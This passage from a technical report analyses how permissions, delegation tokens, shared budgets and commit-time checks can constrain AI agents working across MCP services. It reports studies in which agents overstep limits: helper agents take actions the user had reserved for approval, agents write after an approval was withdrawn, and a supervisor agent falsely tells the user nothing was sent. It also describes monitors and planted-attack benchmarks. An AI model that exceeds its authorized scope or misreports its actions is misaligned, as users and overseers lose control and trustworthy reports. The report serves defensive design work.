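The records are just as scattered, so an auditor who wants to find out why the agent read the third-quarter results has to match entries from three logs by time and client name. Otsuka and colleagues add that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. The July 2026 revision documents a convention for attaching a trace identifier to each call, which would help an auditor join the logs if all three services recorded it. But the identifier would only show that the calls belong together,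 and the auditor would still need evidence that Alice had approved them.

More prompts would be acceptable if people read them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that checking everything "defeats the point of being faster".

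People were reporting their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Both sources concern coding agents, which can ask for permission every few seconds. An OAuth consent screen may appear only once per service, so fatigue may be milder with OAuth. This difference shrinks if finance requires a new token for every exact action and Alice has to approve each one, so the more precise permissions could get less attentive approval.

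In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% said they are more willing to allow read-only access. Judging requests this way would work poorly for the board packet, where the read-only query to finance is the most sensitive of the three calls. But 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Whether Alice treats "read financials" as a harmless read or as sensitive data may depend mostly on the consent screen's wording.

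Asking once about the whole task might work better. The software vendor Hyrax, writing about Anthropic's data, notes that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. Some of those users must have simply wanted a different approach, but they did at least read the plan. Standing rules look less promising. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did, and for most rules participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision.

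### Grants that administrators cannot see

When Alice approves the agent at the document service, that service's authorization server records her approval. If an outside vendor runs the server, Alice's employer may have no list of what she approved. The server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking her again. This is useful for a task that runs overnight, but the permission can remain after the task ends, and perhaps after Alice leaves her job, unless someone revokes it at that service.

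Obot's *Dangerous MCP OAuth Shortcuts are Ruining Security* argues that security teams cannot audit permissions when each server handles OAuth separately and nobody tracks which servers exist. Obot sells a gateway, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the problem is real. Even a good inventory of public servers would soon be out of date, since *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later.

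Many organisations don't give their agents separate identities. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If the board-packet agent shares a key with ten others, finance can't tell which agent made a call, and an administrator can't cut off one agent without cutting off all eleven.

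### How well services check in practice

Local authority works only if each service enforces its own access rules. Several counts from 2026 suggest that many public MCP servers don't. Bloomberry (2026) tracked company-run servers. Zhou and colleagues used search engines for internet-connected devices to find live servers, then contacted each one. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for servers that skip authorization or reuse an earlier authorization without checking who is calling.

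| Source | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberry | About 1,400 | 38.7% required no authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 | 46.4% had missing, stored or reused authorization |
| Padilla | 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth |

Padilla's figure looks far worse than the others partly because it measures whether servers use OAuth. A server that requires a fixed key has authentication but no OAuth, and about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' count would also fail by that measure. The rest of the gap may come from the sample, since Padilla could fully test only 414 of 640 confirmed servers, and open servers are presumably easier to test.

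Servers that use OAuth can still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers, but the researchers had chosen servers that offered this kind of registration, so the percentage doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. They confirmed each flaw by hand, which matters because automated scanners can be unreliable. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that automated scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but that fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct.

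A company's finance system is probably better protected than the average public server, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. Servers inside company networks can't be counted this way. Still, roughly two in five builders left out the checks, which is a good reason to be wary of leaving them to whoever builds each service. We don't yet know whether the July 2026 revision has helped, because the researchers collected their data before it could have had much effect. Dynamic client registration, the source of the most common flaws, will remain in the protocol for at least twelve months after its deprecation.

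## Do a user's limits survive better in a central record or in passed-on permissions?

Alice's request for a board packet limits the agent to one company's figures for one quarter. Suppose she also says that nothing may go to the committee until she has seen the draft. The agent might split the work among helper agents, for example one to query the ledger and another to write the text. The helpers get their instructions from another program instead of from Alice, so her limits have to reach whichever helper makes the final tool call.

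The overseer can keep the user's limits in one central record and check every call against it. Alternatively, each helper can receive the limits with its work, as part of the credential it presents to the service.

### A token that can only shrink

With ordinary OAuth, an agent that wants to give a helper less access than its own must ask the authorization server for a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that avoids this step. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions to it, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

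Macaroons use a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but recovering the key from the code is infeasible. Each code in a macaroon becomes the key for the next one.

Suppose the finance service holds a secret key K and gives the board-packet agent a token for reading results. At 14:00 the agent narrows the token to one company and then to one hour:

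```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7041: read results")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "company = example-corp")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time before 15:00 on 12 November 2026")
```

The finance service computed s0, and the agent computed s1 and s2 itself. The agent gives its helper the three lines of text and s2, but not s0 or s1.

When the helper makes a call, the finance service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s2. If they match, nobody has altered or removed a line. The service then checks each caveat against the company named in the call and its own clock, without contacting any other service. At 14:20 it would return Example Corp's results but refuse a request for another company's, and at 15:01 it would refuse both.

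A helper couldn't get more time by deleting the last line, because it would then have to present s1, which it never received and can't compute from s2. Adding a line that allows access until 16:00 wouldn't work either, because the service requires every caveat to hold. The service also refuses a call if it can't confirm a caveat, so a badly written caveat makes a token unusable instead of loosening its limits.

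A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as confirmation from the company's login system that Alice still works there. The caveat contains a fresh key, encrypted once for the login system and once for the finance service. The login system checks the condition and uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the helper presents along with the first. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a forum shares a stored file with a user, Bob, and a separate service checks Bob's login. The storage service can verify the proof without receiving Bob's name or having a relationship with the login service. These proofs can expire within seconds, so they can reflect recent changes, but the helper must make an extra request for each one.

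The main weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires K, and anyone with K can also create tokens with no caveats. The company's gateway could therefore check finance's macaroons only if finance trusted it with the power to forge them. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this and outline a version that uses public keys. Macaroons are also hard to revoke, like other tokens that a service checks by itself. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes such tokens as extremely hard or even impossible to revoke.

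### Two versions for AI agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures so that a service can check a token without being able to forge one. The token's first block lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. An agent that delegates work adds a signed block that names the helper, states the purpose and sets limits no wider than its own. In one example, a coordinating agent may use any tool, with a $5 ceiling. It allows a research agent to search and browse, with a 50-cent ceiling, and the research agent allows a short-lived helper only to search, with a 10-cent ceiling.

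The protocol checked a chain of five handoffs in less than a millisecond. It also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and repeating a signature check adds little information. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two violated the handoff limit and the required statement of purpose, which are rules that ordinary tokens don't have.

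*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps more of the work in one place. A policy engine examines each call that an agent proposes and issues a signed token for it, which in one example lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. An agent can delegate its token to a helper, but the budget and lifetime can't grow, and the number of remaining handoffs must fall. The action and the resource stay the same, so an agent with a token for the whole ledger couldn't narrow it to one company as it could with a macaroon. A gateway checks the signature, then looks up whether anyone has revoked the token and how much of its budget remains, because both can change after the policy engine signs it.

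On AgentDojo, the set of tasks with planted attacks that Li and colleagues also used, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the tasks, so a company with less predictable requests would probably see more legitimate work blocked. AgentDojo also tests only one agent at a time, so the evidence on delegation comes from small scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a permission or reuse it in another session.

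Both systems can stop a helper from undoing a restriction. Neither set of tests examined whether agents choose sensible restrictions for their helpers.

### What happened when agents passed work along

In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a user's limits survive when agents delegate work. They wrote 600 harmless office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law, and none involves an attempt to trick the agents. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves the later steps for their approval. In one, the user wants the agents to check pending payments to vendors and prepare a batch for review. The agents also have tools to issue the payments, email the vendors and post to the ledger.

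Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of coordinating agents. One was a single agent. Four were peer networks of two to eight agents, in which any agent could hand work to any other. Four were hierarchies, in which one to three levels of supervisors delegated work to the agents below them. They call the hierarchies "centralized" and the peer networks "decentralized", but these terms describe how the agents were organised, not who holds policy authority over the tools.

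Five of the six model configurations used a single model for every agent (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol), and the sixth put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. The paper reports 90,000 runs in total, including those with defences. However, the published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that its results come from 200 tasks instead of 600.

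Without a defence, the five single-model configurations produced these averages:

| Coordination | Tasks with a reserved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer networks | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisor hierarchies | 11.7% | 97.1% |
| – one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| – three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 98.6% |

A user's limit can disappear when one agent fails to pass it on. In one run, a user asked the agents to prepare a child's immunization record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top supervisor passed this on correctly to two team supervisors. One of them forwarded an empty message to its two workers, who inferred the goal from the information they had and each sent the record to the school. The other team received the restriction and stopped at the draft. The top supervisor then incorrectly told the user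 that nothing had been sent.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between hierarchies and peer networks mainly to this kind of restatement. A language model judge placed 88% of the lost limits at the first handoff. But lost limits can't explain most of the violations. With Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level hierarchies, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. Even if the judge overlooked some losses, most of these agents seem to have overstepped while the limit was still in the text of their instructions.

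Hierarchies also had more opportunities to go wrong. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a three-level hierarchy made about 90 tool calls per task, while a peer network made about 15. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of more handoffs and more calls.

The mixed configuration did worst, taking reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.4% when every agent ran GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.6 Sol often left out the user's limit when it delegated. Agents running the same model still rarely took the reserved actions, but those running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did so more often. Testing the lead model alone would therefore have made the whole team look safer than it was.

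### A fixed policy against a narrowed one

Xu and colleagues then tested two defences that bear on where to keep a user's limits. Both start with a policy that a separate language model compiles from the user's request, as in ToolFence. The policy has one rule per tool, which states what the agents may use the tool for and whether they may do so now, only after approval, or never. In the vendor task, the agents may query the payment queue now but may issue payments only after approval.

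Under the fixed policy, called Source in the paper, this set of rules stays outside the team, and a monitor checks every call against it. Under the narrowed policy, called Chain, each agent passes the rules on with the work. At every handoff, a language model can tighten them to suit the next agent's job, but ordinary code prevents it from loosening them. The monitor then checks each call against the version the calling agent received.

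The results below cover the eight arrangements with more than one agent. In each pair, the fixed policy comes first and the narrowed policy second.

| Models | Tasks with a violation, no defence | Tasks with a violation, defended | Required calls blocked | Change in completion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 16.0% | +0.7 / −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 1.4% / 54.5% | −1.9 / −29.3 |
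| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 7.1% | +1.1 / −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% / 0.2% | 1.6% / 32.2% | −4.1 / −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.7% | −1.2 / −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% / 0.0% | 3.5% / 51.7% | −4.5 / −36.3 |

The narrowed policy removed nearly all violations, but largely by stopping the agents from doing their jobs. The model that tightened the rules was given the inherited policy, the next agent's role and that agent's part of the task, but not the user's original request. It often removed permissions that agents further down the chain would need, and no later agent could restore them. In the board-packet case, a supervisor might give a charting helper access to revenue alone, and the helper could not then chart revenue per employee.

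The fixed policy blocked little necessary work but left some violations. Most occurred because no user was present and the test automatically approved any call the monitor wanted confirmed. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, violations fell to at most 0.1% of tasks. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 1.1 points or less elsewhere. Results with a real user would fall somewhere in between, possibly closer to automatic approval, since Claude Code users approve nearly all of their permission prompts.

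This is good evidence against letting language models repeatedly narrow a policy they can't see the reasons for, but not against cryptographic tokens, because language models wrote and narrowed every policy, and no attacker tried to forge or steal one. With a macaroon, ordinary code could add a few predictable caveats, such as the company and the hour. But if a language model chose the caveats, it could restrict a helper too much in the same way, and the cryptography would make the mistake permanent for that helper.

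The test also isn't evidence against checks by services, because no service in it had any authority of its own. A finance department that refused to release unsigned figures would refuse under either defence.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the narrowed policy was both passed along with the work and altered on the way. A signed copy of the original policy could be passed unchanged with every call, and a service that applied it in the same way should reach the same decisions as the central monitor. Xu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Their results support keeping the user's original limits intact, but they don't show that those limits have to stay in a central record.

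### Limits on totals

Separate tokens can't enforce some limits. Suppose Alice allows the board-packet agent to buy one market report. The agent asks two helpers to look for a good one and gives each a token for one purchase. Both find a report and buy it. Each helper stayed within its token's limit, and neither token allowed more than Alice had, but she has paid for two reports. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example of two purchasing agents to show that limiting each agent separately doesn't enforce a limit on the whole task.

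The same thing can happen with money. In a holiday-planning example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and that agent gives a flight agent $1,500. If it also gave $1,500 each to the agents for hotels, restaurants and local transport, each token would allow less than the original budget, but together they would allow $6,000. Prakash says explicitly that the Agent Identity Protocol doesn't prevent this. Its spending limit applies to each token separately, so the surrounding system has to track the total.

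Agents can exceed a shared limit even when they can see how much of it they have used. In *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), teams of three agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials without a running count and in four of five with one. When the program around the agents kept the count and refused the twenty-first command, every trial stopped at exactly 20. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but no team could have exceeded the limit in the last condition, because the program enforced it.

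Agents also overrun their budgets outside experiments, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents. The paper offers a programming library in which code can move a budget but not copy it, so a program that tries to spend the same budget twice won't compile. This prevents double spending by agents inside one program, but agents on separate machines need a shared record.

The usual solution is to reserve part of the limit before spending it:

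1. The helper asks the shared record for one purchase. The record checks that one remains and sets it aside in a single indivisible step, so two helpers can't both take the last one.
2. The helper sends the order with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again. A shop that supports this can recognise a repeated order and ignore it.
3. If the shop confirms the sale, the record marks the purchase as spent. If the shop confirms that no sale took place and none can still go through, the record makes the purchase available again.

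*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that reservations of this kind keep agents within a shared limit when the agents act at the same time, provided the check and the reservation happen in a single step.

The hard case is a request that gets no reply. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers who share a limit of two payments, one each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the system assumes that A has failed and returns its share to the pool. B spends that share, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments. Waiting longer before returning the share makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The share has to stay reserved until somebody establishes what happened to A's payment, and if nobody ever can, the system has to write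 the share off.

Language models make retries harder. Conventional software usually repeats the same request with the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead choose another shop or split the order in two after a timeout. The shop then has no way to recognise the repeat.

A shared record also requires a connection. Suppose one purchase remains and two helpers lose contact with the record and with each other. Neither can tell whether the other has already bought something, so any rule that lets both go ahead risks a second purchase. Zhu and Wang show that assigning the purchase to one helper in advance avoids this risk. That helper can then work offline, but if it doesn't need the purchase, the other can't make it until they reconnect. They checked their method with formal models and simulated crashes, but not with live agents or in a production system.

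In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested a similar method against real services. Their gateway holds one reservation for each approved action and checks the exact request again just before sending it. If the reply is lost, the gateway allows a replacement only after it has evidence that the original request had no effect and has blocked any delayed delivery of it. All 210 trials with the payment company Stripe gave the predicted result. Another 80 runs with Stripe and the email service Resend, involving replacements, conflicting requests and crashes, produced no duplicates. The method needs services that can recognise a repeated request and report its final outcome. Without that support, the gateway keeps an uncertain action reserved and blocks automatic retries.

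The strictest version of AID-Guard, which requires the user to approve an exact list of actions, reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 points, about as much as the worst result for the narrowed policies in MasDrift. The exact list caused this drop, not the reservations. A less strict version completed nine or ten more tasks with no unsafe effects in the test. Wherever the list is kept, requiring approval in advance is a poor fit for an agent that can't predict its own steps.

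A service can sometimes keep the shared record instead of the overseer. If Alice's agents can buy reports from only one shop, the shop can count the purchases. But if she allows $200 in total for reports from one company and printing from another, neither company can see what the agents have spent at the other. Either the overseer must track the total, or someone must divide the $200 between the companies before the work begins.

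## Which design keeps rules accurate and consistent across services?

A shared spending limit is a single number, so it is fairly clear what it means for several services to apply it consistently. For most rules, this is harder to define. Suppose a company lets only the finance team and the company secretary's staff see unpublished results. The company may want that rule to apply in the document and workflow services as well as in finance. It may also want the rule to keep its meaning when somebody turns it into policies, tokens and checks, and want each decision to rest on facts that are still true when the agent acts, such as who works for the company secretary.

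Central authority helps most with applying the same rule everywhere. It can make the other two goals harder to reach, because the overseer works from a translation of each service's terms and often a copy of its data.

### The same rule everywhere

Services that set their own rules end up with very different ones. About two in five of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no authentication. A shared gateway seems to reduce these differences. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 servers from two public directories and succeeded with 76. Of those, 56 ran on Smithery, a commercial platform that requires a login for every server it hosts.

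| Hosting | Servers reached | Required a login | Open to anyone | Connection failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The sample is small, and Sohail points out that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful about security. Still, developers on the platform did not have to add a login themselves.

The overseer can write a rule about unpublished results once, but somebody still has to define "unpublished results" separately for each service. In the finance service, the term covers figures that the board has not yet approved. In the document service, it also covers any draft that quotes those figures, and in the workflow service, it covers a notification whose preview shows the first lines of the draft. A rule that callers must log in doesn't need separate definitions, because it means the same thing for a mail server and a ledger.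 DADL's four access levels also avoid this work, but only because they describe what a tool does and leave out what its data means.

### What "Q3 2026" means outside the finance service

Suppose the agent requests a token to read Example Corp's Q3 2026 results, and the request goes to the authorization server that handles logins for the whole company. That server can confirm that Alice has logged in and that it recognises the agent's client. But a general authorization server handles "Q3 2026" only as text. To judge the request, it would also have to work out which months the period covers, whether Alice may see Example Corp's results, and whether the requested limits make sense together. The finance service can check all three because its own software runs the query.

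The "entity" field causes similar trouble. "Example Corp" could mean only the parent company or the whole group, including a subsidiary it is quietly trying to sell. A central rule that lets the agent read "example-corp" may be harmless if the name means only the parent, but cause a leak if it means the group. The same problem arises when a gateway translates the call for its decision point.

There are three ways to supply the missing knowledge:

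- **Tight coupling.** Finance can run its own authorization server, built around its ledger. This works well for systems that one company or vendor builds together. It doesn't carry over to a setting where any agent may call any MCP server, and a company with many services ends up with many authorization servers.
- **Shared vocabulary.** Services can agree on standard terms for things like reporting periods and companies, so that one server can interpret requests for all of them. Committees take a long time to agree on such terms, and some services will never adopt them.
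- **Asking the service.** The authorization server can send the request to finance's decision point before it issues the token. The answer then comes from people who understand the data, but the central server can't decide without finance, and each new token requires another call. Finance's answer can also become outdated before the agent uses the token.

Under all three designs, finance staff have to explain their terms, whether when they build the server, when they map the ledger to the standard, or through a decision point that answers each request. A company therefore can't avoid involving each department by choosing central authority.

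### How an approval loses its limits

Even when everyone understands a rule, part of it can be lost before it reaches the service. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to one business contact. The system correctly records a policy that specifies both the content and the recipient, but then issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

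The mail service worked correctly, but it never received the limits on recipients and content. A stronger signature on the credential wouldn't fix this. The system must either send those limits to the mail service to check or enforce them before the request arrives.

Zhou and Zhang state a general condition for avoiding this:

```
α( E( M(P) ) )  ⊆  ⟦P⟧
```

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives every effect those controls would allow. α restates these effects in the policy's terms, since a service describes them in its own terms, such as a message sent to a certain address. The right-hand side is the set of effects the policy permits. The formula means that everything the controls allow must fall within what the user approved.

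The condition concerns what the agent could do, so a system can violate it even if the agent behaves perfectly. In the mail example, the agent might send only the summary to Alice, but the controls would also have let it write to Bob. Controls that block some approved actions, or even every message, still satisfy the condition, though the user gets less done.

For the board packet, a token with the broad scope "financials.read" violates the condition unless finance or the gateway checks the arguments as well.

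Software can verify the condition only when the policy and the description of each tool's effects use a restricted formal language, the translation α never leaves out a possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an "effect contract" listing what it may read, send and change, and who may receive the data. An incomplete contract would let unauthorized effects through, while an overcautious one would block legitimate work. Somebody would also have to revise the contract whenever the tool changed, even if its name and arguments stayed the same, as they might if a charting tool started forwarding its data to an outside company.

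Products already in use have this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the user's approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In one case, the user approved a command on the screen and the product ran it with arguments the screen had left out. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the count is weak evidence of how common such failures are across the industry.

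### Who writes the mapping

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a central permission system that relies on each application to translate its operations into the policy's terms. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, might divide events by year, month and day. The application also supplies a function that takes the name and arguments of a call and returns the permissions the call needs.

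Suppose an agent asks a calendar for all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. The calendar's function could list the 46 days individually or round up to all of January and February. A second function from the application then subtracts whatever the user's permissions cover, because AC4A has no information about what a month is. AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains.

AC4A therefore enforces whatever the application declares. If the calendar's function returned only January for the same call, an agent with permission for January could read half of February too. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that their system can't detect such an error. Their sample calendar function shows how easily one can arise. It chooses the required permission by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the operation's name and treats everything else as a read. If the calendar had an operation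 called "delete_event", an agent would need only read permission to use it.

A mapping can also change meaning as the service grows. In AC4A, permission for a day covers everything under that day in the tree. If the calendar's developers later add working hours there, existing permissions cover those too. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage, since old permissions continue to work. But if finance added notes on pending lawsuits under each quarter, every agent with access to a quarter would gain access to its notes without anyone approving it.

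It makes the most sense for application developers to write these mappings, although outsiders sometimes can. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for the web version of Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help. It specifies which parts of the page AC4A should hide from an agent that operates a browser. Such a mapping can stop working when the page's design changes, and AC4A leaves visible any part of the page that the mapping doesn't mention. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to write and maintain mappings their system's most significant practical limitation. They demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking but did not measure how often developers get the mappings wrong.

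### When permission changes at 10:02

A correct rule with a correct mapping can still lead to the wrong decision if the facts are out of date. For example, if the overseer decides on finance's behalf using a copy of finance's permissions that it refreshes every fifteen minutes, it can miss a change made since the last refresh.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The overseer refreshes its copy |
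| 10:02 | Finance withdraws Alice's access to Example Corp's results because of a merger |
| 10:06 | The agent requests the results, and the overseer allows the call because its copy still lists Alice |
| 10:07 | The agent puts the figures into the draft packet |
| 10:15 | The overseer refreshes its copy |
| 10:16 | The agent requests another figure, and the overseer refuses |

The withdrawal took 13 minutes to take effect, and tokens can make the delay much longer. If the overseer had issued a one-hour token at 10:14, a finance server that only verified tokens would have accepted it until 11:14, 72 minutes after the withdrawal. More frequent refreshes and shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, and finance could also notify the overseer of each change. A decision point that read finance's own records would have refused the call at 10:06.

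The refusal at 10:16 also doesn't undo what happened at 10:07. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of withdrawing permission depends on how far the work has gone. Withdrawal can prevent further reads, but the figures already in the draft need separate controls. If the agent has submitted a notice to the workflow service, only that service can still stop the notice. Nobody can take back figures that the reviewers have already received.

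The overseer sometimes has more current information than the service. If Alice moves to another department at 10:02 and the company directory records it, an overseer that reads the directory directly would refuse her agent at once, while a finance service that imports staff lists overnight would let it continue until the next day. The decision on the third-quarter results needs current facts about people, which central directories tend to have, and about resources, which services tend to have.

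### Checking at the moment of the write

In the other five of the 17 flaws Santos-Grueiro examined, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, if a user approved running a script and someone then rewrote it, OpenClaw would still run it.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models each worked through 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, either the approval's owner withdrew it or a condition behind it changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without valid authority.

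| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards blocked the remaining runs. The results without a signal look worse than they are, since in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9 times. The strongest models nearly always respected a notice, but among the five only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool.

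Better models can't solve the whole problem, because some changes come after the agent's last chance to react. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. When the approval arrives, LangChain carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs where something had changed, the model had no turn between the change and the write, and LangChain made 28 writes, all without valid authority.

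Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization. The service making the change must confirm, in the same indivisible step as the write, that a valid approval covers this exact action and that the facts behind the approval still hold. With this check, all 28 corresponding writes failed.

The indivisible step is essential. In another test, one service stored the approvals and a second stored the tickets that agents tried to change. Each combination below gave the same result in all 15 runs.

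| Check before the write | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Has the ticket changed? | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Reread the approval and the ticket | Refused | Write goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the last row, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for one exact action, and the ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. The approval service rechecks the approval when it issues the reservation, so the late withdrawal in this test came in time to stop the write.

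A withdrawal made after the reservation exists can't stop the write until the reservation expires, but the company can choose how long that delay lasts. In a test on cloud servers, at least 95% of writes to separate records still succeeded with reservations that lasted a tenth of a second. When sixteen agents tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write made the others' reservations out of date. On average, the new software took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program that made the same checks.

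An overseer that collects facts from several services can also combine them wrongly. Suppose a reviewer approves version 7 of the board packet, and the agent then produces version 8. A second reviewer approves version 8 but withdraws the approval a minute later. If the overseer checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether anyone approved the current version, both checks pass, the first because of version 7 and the second because of the withdrawn approval. Yet no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring a single approval to satisfy every condition. The error appeared only in cases built to produce it, so nobody has shown how often it happens in practice.

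These results affect where to put the final check. An overseer in front of the document service can't combine its own check and the service's write into one indivisible step unless the service cooperates. The overseer can still be responsible for the approval, but the service has to confirm it, and the company needs a rule for what happens when the two disagree. The method also helps less with the finance query, which is a read. Finance has to make its check as it releases the figures, because they can't be recalled afterward.

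### Zanzibar

The best evidence that a central engine can be both current and fast comes from Google. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores and checks permissions for Google's applications, including Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube. These applications keep their permissions in Zanzibar itself, so the central record is the original and doesn't have to catch up with the applications. In simplified form, the entry for a reader of the board packet would be:

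```
document:q3-packet#viewer@alice
```

It means Alice is a viewer of the document q3-packet. To answer quickly, Zanzibar keeps replicas of all its data around the world, and some of them are a few seconds behind. Suppose Bob has left the audit committee. Alice removes him from the packet's readers at 10:02:00, and the agent adds the third-quarter figures at 10:02:03. Bob opens the packet two seconds later, and the nearest replica has data only up to 10:01:58. If Zanzibar answered from that replica, Bob would see figures the agent added after he lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

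Zanzibar could always fetch the latest data, but that would be slow. It uses consistency tokens, called zookies, to work out when it has to:

1. When the agent is about to save the figures, the document service asks Zanzibar whether it may edit the packet. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie containing the time, 10:02:03.
2. The document service saves the zookie together with the new version of the packet.
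3. When Bob opens the packet, the document service sends the zookie to Zanzibar and asks whether he may view it.
4. Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as 10:02:03. The nearest replica is too old, so Zanzibar gets newer data from elsewhere, finds Bob's removal and refuses.

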